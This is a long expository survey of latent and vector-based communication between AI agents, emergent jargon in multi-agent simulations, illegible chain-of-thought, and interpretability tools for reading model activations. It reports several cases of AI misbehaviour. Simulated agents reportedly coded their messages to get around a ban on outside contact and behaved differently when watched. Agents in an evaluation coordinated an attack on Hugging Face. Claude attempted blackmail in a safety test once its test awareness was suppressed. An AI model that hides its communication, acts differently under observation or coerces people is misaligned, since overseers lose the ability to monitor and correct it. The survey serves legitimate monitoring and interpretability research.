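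*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) audited LatentMAS by changing the content of the caches while keeping the channel in place. On tasks that the receiver could solve unaided, the audit detected no benefit from content specific to the question. Much of LatentMAS's success on such tasks may therefore come from something other than what the earlier agents worked out.

When Zou and colleagues replaced the cache with text, accuracy fell, which seemed to favor the cache. But they had kept only the last 128 tokens of that text, and the fall may have come from this shortening. According to the audit, agents using full text throughout scored 92.3% on GSM8K, compared with 85.5% for the shortened messages.

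Messages are more likely to matter when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, as in the game about Alice. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* includes such a task, in which each agent has only part of the scientific evidence.

### Newer connectors, and a code trained through use

Much of the other work from 2026 tries to reduce the compute that connectors need or to make them more widely usable. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert the sender's final vectors with an orthogonal transformation, a rotation or reflection like the one in the two-number example. A formula gives the transformation directly, so there is no connector to train. They tested the method on four models from two families.

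*J-Comm* (2026) lets models with different vocabularies and vector sizes communicate, and keeps the message the same length however long the sender computes. In *Thought Blocks* (2026), a trained component writes the cache entries directly, so the sender doesn't have to produce a series of vectors first. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the message smaller by sending only selected new cache entries, and reports that this largely preserves performance.

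In these systems, people decide what the message consists of, and if they train anything, it is mostly the connector. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, for example, states that it trained an adapter around unchanged models and did not test whether the models would develop a protocol without supervision.

DiffMAS, described in *Learning to Communicate* (2026), comes closer to the agents of 2016 and 2017. Several agents add vectors to a shared record, and training compares the final answer with the correct one. Backpropagation carries the error through every agent's contribution, so training changes how each agent writes its vectors and how it uses the other agents' vectors. The vectors can take on meanings they didn't have before. But DiffMAS starts from language models that already represent the world in detail, and its designers fixed the order of the agents and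 the form of the record.

| System | What a model passes on | What was learned for the exchange | What people designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Blended word embeddings | Nothing | The blending and the debate |
| Ramesh and Li | One vector from layer 26 | Nothing, or one matrix per pair of models | The choice of layer and the replacement |
| LatentMAS | The cache from every layer | Nothing | The roles, the feedback and the correction |
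| Cache-to-Cache | The cache, through a fuser | The fuser and its switches | The matching of tokens and layers |
| DiffMAS | A growing record of vectors | How agents write and use the vectors | The order of the agents and the form of the record |

### Use outside research

There is little public evidence that anyone uses these methods in commercial products. *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 methods up to July 2026, describes the field as young. Companies store and reuse caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but the survey treats this as separate from sending messages. Anthropic and Google have published protocols for connecting agents and tools, and these protocols standardize messages in text.

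One obstacle is that a system has to run a model itself to read or replace the model's vectors, and companies that sell access to their models over the internet normally return only text. Ramesh and Li acknowledge that their method can't work with text-only access. A company could still connect its own models internally through their vectors, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

A design like Cache-to-Cache also needs many connectors to link a large group of models. If every model in a group of ten sends to every other, the group needs 90 fusers, one for each direction between each pair. With a common format, it would need only 20 converters, two for each model. *Beyond tokens* lists such a format among the open problems, since a converter that works for the models it was trained on may fail for others.

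Caches are also much larger than the text they replace. If a model stores 65,536 two-byte numbers for each token, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up 131 megabytes, while the text takes a few kilobytes. Sending the cache may be almost instant within one machine, but it takes just over a second on a connection that carries 125 megabytes a second. If sending the cache saves 1.3 seconds of writing, as in Fu and colleagues' timing test, then transferring it over that connection and converting and inserting the vectors would use up almost all the time saved.

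### What the transcript leaves out

When agents exchange text, a developer can save the conversation and use it to find out which agent made a mistake. With LatentMAS, the saved text contains only the question, the instructions and the last agent's output. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" that turns the vectors into text, but the next agent may not have relied on the information in that text. Text messages between agents can also be hard to understand, although a saved copy contains the whole message.

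CIPHER is easier to inspect than the other systems because a reader can look up the word nearest to each blend to get a rough version of the message. This lookup hides the alternatives that the blend was meant to preserve.

A hidden channel also creates security problems. *Beyond tokens* cites evidence that checking only the visible text can miss a cache that someone has tampered with. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because the text stays hidden, but *Beyond tokens* warns that vectors can also leak private information. It recommends that each agent send a short readable statement with its vectors and that the two be linked cryptographically. The link can show that nobody altered the vectors on the way, but not that the statement describes them accurately.

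Ramesh and Li suggest translating such vectors based on the beliefs they produce in a listening model, as *Translating Neuralese* did for its agents' messages, but leave this for future work.

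## Text that people cannot follow: jargon among agents and drift in written reasoning

When agents exchange text instead of vectors, a developer can save every word, but people may still be unable to follow the transcript. Groups of language-model agents sometimes develop their own jargon, and a single model's written reasoning can drift from ordinary English during training. Much of the jargon has a plain meaning, but the drifted reasoning is harder to explain, and some of it may mean nothing.

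### Eight simulated towns

In September 2026 Emergence, an AI company in New York, reported that agents in its simulated towns had developed expressions that outsiders struggled to understand. The company started eight worlds with ten agents each. Each of seven worlds ran on a single developer's model, and the eighth mixed several models. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site that studied the company's full report, the researchers observed most of the worlds for 16 days. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the world running on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, died out on the fourth day.

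The agents managed resources, built tools and voted on shared decisions. They also had a central bank and a reputation system. The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) suggests that agents that can lose their reputation have more reason to develop words for trust.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform as the company used it for an earlier study of five worlds. Each agent has three kinds of memory. The first automatically records events and conversations. The second is a diary of summaries that the agent writes and later rereads. The third contains notes on the agent's relationships with the other agents, such as how much it trusts each one.

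The platform accesses its language models through a text interface, so conversations between the agents don't change the models' weights. A new phrase can last only if it stays in text that an agent rereads, such as a message or a diary. Facebook's negotiating bots were different because training changed their networks.

### What the phrases meant

One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", so this probably means that the paper became more accurate with each of three reviews. The blog SmarterArticles plausibly infers that "cold hands" is related to "cold read", another of the agents' terms. In the DeepSeek world, a "forge-smith" was an agent that built tools for others.

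La Nación and The Insider give meanings and counts for four expressions:

| Expression | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | Past actions stay on record and count later | Nearly 5,000 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
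| "clean null" | OpenAI | A confirmed absence of a signal, used as evidence | 863 |

The ten agents used "ledger remembers who" nearly 5,000 times in 16 days, an average of about 31 times a day per agent, so often that it was more a slogan than information.

### How a phrase spreads

Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder, told The Guardian that individual agents introduced the expressions and others picked them up. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli has studied this process for two decades, beginning with a simple model called the Naming Game. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), a post that reuses the title of a 2006 paper, he explains how a group in this model can settle on one name for something without a leader.

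In the usual version, each agent keeps a list of names. When two agents meet, the speaker uses a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener doesn't know the name, it adds it. If the listener does know it, both agents delete every other name. Suppose four agents need a name for an independent reviewer:

1. A invents "cold hands" and uses it with B, who adds it. C invents "outside eyes" and uses it with D, who adds that.
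2. C meets B and uses "outside eyes". B now has both names.
3. A meets B and uses "cold hands". B knows it, so both keep only that name.
4. B uses "cold hands" with D and then with C. Each adds it to "outside eyes".
5. A uses "cold hands" with D and then with C. Both know it by now, and they delete "outside eyes".

All four agents now use "cold hands", although none of them could see the whole group. If they had met in a different order, they could have settled on "outside eyes" instead.

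Baronchelli and Damon Centola tested the idea on people in 2015. They asked pairs of participants to name a face and rewarded them when they chose the same name. Everyone came to use the same name when anyone could be paired with anyone else, but different names could persist in different parts of the network when people met only certain others. In a later experiment, language-model agents also settled on shared conventions, and the groups developed biases that their individual members didn't have.

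Given these results, it is unsurprising that Emergence's agents developed jargon. They met repeatedly, remembered earlier exchanges and had to coordinate, and a shared expression saved them from explaining the same thing again. Baronchelli adds that the agents used some of these expressions as patterns for making new ones, a process the Naming Game doesn't cover.

### How much was opaque

The study rated 40% of messages as opaque in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world, according to The Insider. La Nación reports about 55%, 50% and over 40%, but these are peaks from the first few days.

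If The Insider's figures cover the whole run, as they appear to, the share of opaque messages must have fallen after the peak. Suppose 55% of the Gemini world's messages were opaque for three days and the 16-day average was 40%. With the same number of messages every day, the average for the other 13 days would be (16 × 40 − 3 × 55) ÷ 13, or about 37%. That is hard to reconcile with accounts in which the agents' language grew steadily less intelligible.

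Language models did the rating, with instructions to judge whether an observer with technical training could recover the general meaning of a message. SmarterArticles attributes the ratings to "human reviewers", and La Nación describes the opaque messages as ones the researchers couldn't understand. The Insider's version is more credible because it describes the method and warns against reading the figures as the share of messages that people failed to decipher.

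A rating of this kind depends heavily on the assumed reader. Most people can't understand a hospital note that reads "pt SOB, r/o PE", but a nurse knows it means that the patient is short of breath and should be checked for a blood clot in the lungs. The language models may also have been better or worse than people at guessing what a message meant. Asking people to rate a sample of the same messages would show how far the percentages apply to human readers.

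Agents can repeat a stock phrase often and still write messages that are mostly easy to follow. The share of opaque messages reached about 20% in the DeepSeek world but mostly stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. Yet the most repeated of the four expressions, "ledger remembers who", came from the Mistral world.

It is too early to treat these percentages as properties of the models. As Baronchelli points out, the study is a preprint and Emergence ran each world only once, so another run with the same model might turn out differently. The platform also feeds the agents live news and weather, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to trace long-term behavior to a single cause inside the simulation. SmarterArticles noted in late September that Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis.

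### Jargon and concealment

The headlines claimed far more than the study found, as in Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). La Nación's headline also attributed a motive to the agents, saying that they invented a language to keep humans out.

According to The Insider, Emergence notes in its report that shared jargon is not in itself evidence of deliberate concealment. Baronchelli agrees that the study shows neither an entirely new language nor agents hiding their conversations on purpose. He divides the difficult messages into those that were compressed, those that relied on shared metaphors, and those that used technical terms without clearly referring to anything.

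Nitta made a stronger claim to La Nación about a separate episode. The researchers had forbidden the agents in the Claude world to contact anyone outside the simulation. He said the agents stopped using the word "contact", put their messages into code and kept trying, while appearing to behave whenever they noticed someone was watching. If the transcripts confirm this, it would be evidence of concealment, unlike "cold hands", because the agents changed their wording after a ban and did so to get around it. But agents might also avoid a word just because a rule mentions it. To tell the difference, a reader would need to see what the agents wrote before and after the ban and what they then did.

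Nitta also has a commercial interest in the result. Emergence promotes a technique that would require agents to prove mathematically that an action is safe before taking it, and this technique looks more attractive if people can't rely on reading what agents write.

His more general point, that people can observe a conversation without understanding it, doesn't depend on deception. The linguist Tony Thorne, who read some of the messages, compared them to professional jargon, which only insiders understand. Doctors and lawyers don't usually use technical terms to exclude anyone, but outsiders still have trouble following them.

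### Codes under designed conditions

Emergence did not set out to produce a dialect, so its study can't easily show which conditions caused one. *GlossoGen* (2026) creates the conditions deliberately. The agents have a limited budget for communicating and a "postmortem" stage in which they can look back on how the task went. Under these conditions, language models developed codes that were no longer English but had productive rules, which can form new expressions. New agents could learn the codes.

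Such rules are a form of compositionality, which researchers often struggled to get from agents that learned to signal from scratch. Language models have an advantage because they already know many compositional languages. If a newcomer can learn a code from examples, a patient human reader probably could too.

The budget may work like the length penalty that shortened messages in Chaabouni and colleagues' signalling game. Language models normally write full English sentences, and a tight budget discourages this.

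In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) looked instead at languages that agents had proposed on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. The paper's subtitle mentions two purposes, saving tokens and evading oversight. PulseAugur, a site that summarizes research, reports concern that current oversight methods may not remain sufficient as agents' communication grows more sophisticated. However, a proposal is weaker evidence than a phrase in regular use, because other agents may never adopt it.

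### Drift in one model's reasoning

A model can also develop odd habits in text it writes for itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known early case in its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. It trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model became far better at competition mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages.

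DeepSeek began training its next model, R1, with several thousand readable examples. It later added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in that language, on top of the reward for accuracy. If a correct answer to an English question earns 1 point, a correct solution with 60% of its words in English scores 1.6, and one entirely in English scores 2. A wrong answer entirely in English scores only 1, so keeping to English can't make up for a mistake.

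DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but accepted the loss because people preferred readable reasoning. The loss is a small, measured example of the "monitorability tax", the performance given up to keep reasoning readable.

One explanation for the loss is that switching languages helps the model. Li, Xin and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) and found that forcing a model to keep to a single language lowered its accuracy on a set of math problems by 5.6 percentage points. But blocking words the model would have written may disrupt its reasoning for other reasons, so the drop doesn't prove that the second language expressed anything the first could not. In any case, someone who reads both Chinese and English can follow a mixture of the two.

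OpenAI's o3 kept to English words but used some of them strangely. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, published extracts from o3's reasoning in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage" recur, sometimes twice in a row, where they make no obvious sense, so knowing English is little help in following these passages.

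*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) looked for the problem more widely, in 14 reasoning models. Many of them, though not the Claude models, produced illegible reasoning and then switched back to readable answers. Their reasoning became less legible on harder questions. This is a problem for monitoring, because hard tasks are where Korbak and colleagues expect written reasoning to be most informative.

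In 2026 the idea of a private language came up again with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, writes that the models were "seemingly inventing their own internal language". The post quotes Anthropic on how it reviews a new model's behavior during reward training, looking for unexpected actions and signs that the model is exploiting loopholes in its tasks. Such a review is a good way to find strange text early, but researchers would also have to find that the words have stable meanings to show that the text is a language.

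### Compression, leftover habit or filler

Compression explains some of the agents' jargon well. "Cold read" is seven words shorter than "verification by someone with no stake in the outcome", so using it 1,472 times saved about 10,000 words. SmarterArticles argues that the agents' sentences were dense rather than nonsensical, since a reader who learns the terms can work out what they mean. But compression doesn't explain why an agent would repeat "ledger remembers who" 31 times a day, or why o3 would write the same word twice in a row.

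Some of o3's vocabulary is better explained as a leftover habit. Training on rewards strengthens everything in a successful answer, including words that contributed nothing. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gets it right five times, so its average reward is 0.5. By chance, "overshadow" appears in three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Each right answer containing the word counts 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 toward it, and each wrong one counts 0.5 against it. The total is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the word becomes slightly more likely.

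The next batch could just as easily push it down again. But a reward that depends only on the answer does nothing to return the word to its normal frequency in English, so its frequency can drift far from normal over many batches. Some developers limit this drift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The garbled dialogue of Facebook's bots had a similar cause, but there a second agent could adapt to the odd phrasing and make it useful.

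Filler is text that has no meaning for the model. It might still help by giving the model more computation before it answers. Pause markers did this in the Coconut experiments, though the gain was small. If strange words play the same role, they can't be translated, even if they are useful.

Jose's results don't clearly favor any of these explanations. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts mattered. But when he sampled several attempts at the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less accurate than the others. If the strange text were a better way of thinking, the less legible attempts should have been more accurate.

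The fall in accuracy may also come partly from the unfamiliar input, the weakness Lowe and colleagues identified in tests on signalling agents. A more precise test would keep the length the same and replace each strange word with another equally strange one. If accuracy held up, the words were probably filler, but if it fell, at least some of them carried specific information, which researchers could then try to identify.

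### Text that is open to study but hard to read

None of this is neuralese in the technical sense, because the content still passes through words. An odd word can carry no more information than any other token, and it does not increase opaque serial depth as Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it.

The medium matters in practice because people can study text with ordinary methods, without access to the models' internals. A researcher could collect all 863 uses of "clean null", guess its meaning from half of them and see whether the guess makes sense of the rest. The researcher could also test a guess against what the agents do next. If they treat a question as settled after every "cold read", the phrase probably means an independent check. Once one reader has worked out a glossary, others can use it.

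But compiling a glossary takes time, and a monitor may have only seconds before an agent acts. The Emergence worlds involved more than 850,000 calls to language models. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 7,100 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Developers would therefore have to give much of the reading to other models, which may misread the jargon too. The agents can also change what a term means before the glossary is finished, and researchers cannot define a term that never referred to anything.

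Ordinary words with a new local meaning may cause more trouble than odd ones. A reader who sees "a paper that ate three cold hands" can at least tell that something needs explaining. If agents replaced "contact" with a harmless word, as Nitta's account suggests, each message might look clear to a rater that didn't know about the substitution. Such substitutions could therefore be present even when few messages are rated opaque.

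A group of agents can be hard to supervise even when they use plain words. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a shared message board to organize an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates advanced models, investigated with Redwood Research. Baronchelli recounts that the agents gave practical force to terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner", which helped them share files and manage common resources. Anyone reading the board could have guessed what those words meant, but would still have had to notice what the agents were using them to do.

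## Attempts to put a language model's vectors into words

Researchers have built tools that turn a language model's vectors into single words, lists of features or whole English sentences, and some of the results hold up under testing. So some neuralese may be readable, although people often describe it as unreadable because a vector of several thousand numbers gives them nowhere to start. With a phrase like "cold read", a person can work out what agents mean by reading enough messages that contain it. The more fluent the English a tool produces, the harder it is to tell whether the translation is right.

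### Single words: the logit lens

The logit lens, the tool that needs the least computation, reuses the table that turns a model's final vector into a score, or "logit", for each token. The table contains one list of numbers per token, and the lens applies it to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers.

Suppose vectors have two numbers, and the table contains (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (0.5, 0.5) for "web". To score a token, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A middle-layer vector of (3, 1) gives "spider" a score of 3, "web" 2 and "eight" 1, which convert to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The reading is "spider", even if the model goes on to write "eight".

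*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) applied the lens to a model that wrote its reasoning in an encoded form. The lens recovered the original English best at around layer 58, and a smaller model turned the recovered words into readable paragraphs. Because the code stood for English words, this was easier than reading vectors that never had to become text.

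### One property at a time: probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests a vector for a single property, such as whether it came from French text. To train one, a researcher collects vectors from French texts and from other texts, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. If the French vectors average (4, 1) and the others average (1, 1), the classifier only needs to check whether the first number is large.

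A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the information matters, researchers can push the vector in the direction that separates the two groups and see what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The direction was the difference between the model's vectors for a prompt saying the model was being tested and its vectors for a matching control prompt. In the three safety evaluations where the model had shown signs of recognizing a test, subtracting more of this direction made the model write less about being tested.

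### Recurring features: sparse autoencoders

Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each vector into a few features from a long list, then rebuilds the vector from them. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once.

For example, the vector (3, 4) is 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1), but it is also 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If all three directions are on the list, the autoencoder will favor (0.6, 0.8) because that takes one feature instead of two.

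The features have no names, so someone has to read the texts in which each one is strongest and guess what it represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that such tools "don't speak for themselves".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used features to explain why Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's result. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, so it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. That feature influenced the reported answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

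### Answers and descriptions in English

LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about vectors. The training examples come from conversations for which researchers already know the answers. In one, the user asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The model being trained gets vectors from the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with logical paradoxes.

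*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to any question a researcher wants to ask. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training, and it works like this:

1. The original model reads a text, and the software saves its vectors from one layer.
2. The software inserts these vectors into the oracle's prompt, in place of special placeholder tokens.
3. The researcher adds a question in English, and the oracle writes an answer.

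*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers pose the question with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favor whichever comes last.

An oracle can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the vector and bases its answer on that text. It might then answer "evaluation" because the text looks like a test, even if the original model hadn't recognized it as one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the vector contains a concept but the oracle doesn't put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles'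 scores by 10%.

They also developed the natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions. One copy of the model writes a description of a vector, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. In training, the first copy gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. The researchers score the match by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average vector. If the average guess has an error of 10 and the rebuilt vector an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3 ÷ 10 = 0.7. Their trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

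This reward does not favor English. In some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the rebuilt vectors kept improving, much as the English of Facebook's bots broke down while they kept making deals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalizing drift. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The rebuilt vectors got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

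### J-space: the words a model is ready to use

The most detailed evidence that people can read part of a model's unspoken reasoning comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They improved on the logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers because those layers may represent the same content in different coordinates. Their "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, measures what a vector tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on:

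1. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in a token's vector would change the final vectors of that token and of later ones.
2. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for the layer. Averaging separates a vector's general tendency from its use in one particular text.
3. To read a vector, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual table of tokens.

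In the two-number example, suppose an earlier layer stores the same content in reverse order, as (1, 3). The logit lens would give "eight". But if changing the first number in that layer mainly affects the second number in the final layer, and vice versa, the matrix turns (1, 3) back into (3, 1), and the J-lens gives "spider".

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. J-space is the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to the brain's "global workspace", which, according to a theory in neuroscience, makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

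In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the model wrote neither word.

To test whether the model uses such words, the researchers swapped them. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of each vector unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with one unspoken step like this, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

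Swapping the intermediate word, "spider", took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, "8", so the model appears to identify the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction had simply contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Other tasks don't depend on J-space at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

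| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Detected | Detected |

The model must therefore also represent the passage's language in another form, which it uses to write Spanish and to detect French.

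### What lies outside J-space

J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors at any layer. This figure does not measure how much of the model's computation involves J-space.

To estimate that share better, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from every token's vector across a band of layers, leaving in the directions for words the model was about to write. This mostly had little effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text, and its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed. But in the strongest version of the test, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Translation and summarizing also got much worse. Anthropic says J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

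Removing J-space harmed the model's performance on GSM8K arithmetic problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written steps seem to partly replace J-space, because the model can write down an intermediate result instead of holding it internally.

The J-lens looks for directions linked to words, so J-space is expected to contain words. A comparison with another method gives stronger evidence that these directions matter. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken concept by averaging vectors from prompts that hinted at it, then split each probe into a part inside J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering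 J-space.

J-space readings can also help explain a model's behavior in safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that is about to be shut down and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before it answered. When the researchers removed these and related words from its vectors, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, but its good behavior had partly depended on recognizing the test.

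Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. Some readings make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A behavior that training has made automatic might bypass J-space, as writing fluent Spanish does. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

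### Decoding Coconut and CODI

Coconut and CODI are a more direct test of whether people can read neuralese than Claude is, because they feed their vectors back to themselves, while Claude normally writes out its longer reasoning as text.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens on both, but only for arithmetic, because the models hardly needed their vectors for logic puzzles. In one question, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top readings from Coconut's vectors included 30, 40 and 70, the results of the expected steps 3 × 10, 8 × 5 and 30 + 40.

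For each vector, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the ten most likely tokens and checked whether a full set of expected steps was there:

- When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, they found the steps 93% of the time. For the other three models they tested, the figure was 65% to 71%.
- When the models answered wrongly, they found the steps only 24% to 36% of the time.
- They found steps from unrelated problems in 2% to 8% of cases, even when they counted the best of five, so the matches were not just luck.

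In these figures, gaps in the decoded steps could be filled with numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the figures for the other three models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their vectors mostly held the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them. Signs such as "+" and "×" rarely appeared in any model.

A second test did not require knowing the solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe guessed which calculation had produced each decoded number, then changed a number in the question and predicted the new reading. If each sudoku took 6 minutes, for example, the 40 should become 48. They made three such changes for every step. For 93% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found a chain in which they predicted every step correctly for at least one change, and for 67% they found one in which they predicted every step correctly for all three.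 With a larger Llama model, Coconut's results were up to 49 percentage points lower.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in CODI. In three-step problems, the model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors. Longer chains may be harder to decode. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used the logit lens to look for the intermediate values of a repeated calculation. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Liang and Pan found that models encode these values in tasks of fewer than three steps.

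*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) decoded a model's vectors as it worked on one-digit arithmetic, and also found that the readings looked different when the model got the answer wrong. In those cases the correct digit did not rise steadily through the ranking, and the readings fluctuated or drifted. A monitor could perhaps use these patterns as a warning even when it couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

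*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* goes further and calls the vectors "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". Part of its evidence is that they closely resemble the internal vectors of a model that writes out the same steps. But both models are working on the same problem, so their vectors would probably be similar anyway. Aswal and colleagues found that even untrained models show patterns that others had attributed to reasoning in vectors. When vectors did affect the answer, the effect often came from a few directions, so a full description of a vector could consist largely of things that had no effect on the answer.

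### Checking a fluent description

Longer descriptions can contain more errors. Given a text about Korean historical records, a natural language autoencoder generated the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more reliable if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens.

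They could check these claims against the text. A claim about what the model believes or plans can't be checked this way, so the best check is to predict how changing the vector will affect what the model does, and then test that prediction. Andreas and colleagues judged a translation by the beliefs it produced in a listener, and here the listener is the model itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test on a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Opus 4.6's vector suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit and related words to a mouse and its related words throughout the description, and had the second copy of the model turn both versions back into vectors. Then they added the difference between these two vectors to the original model's vector. The model stopped ending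 the poem with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended with "mouse" or "house".

This is only moderate evidence of a plan, because adding a vector for "mouse" might make the model more likely to write that word in any context. Another test avoids this problem. The researchers told the model in a prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and when the user then asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the vector. The edit named no particular number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. The effect was fragile and did not appear when the researchers tried the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

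A successful edit supports the part of the description that the researchers changed, but the rest could still be invented. A failed edit doesn't prove that the description is wrong, since the plan may be in another layer or spread over several tokens. The model may also hold information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behavior, which other methods may detect.

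The computation needed to describe vectors limits how much anyone can check. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every vector from one layer in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer for each vector, which makes it practical for finding passages to examine more closely.

### Would long reasoning in vectors stay close to human concepts?

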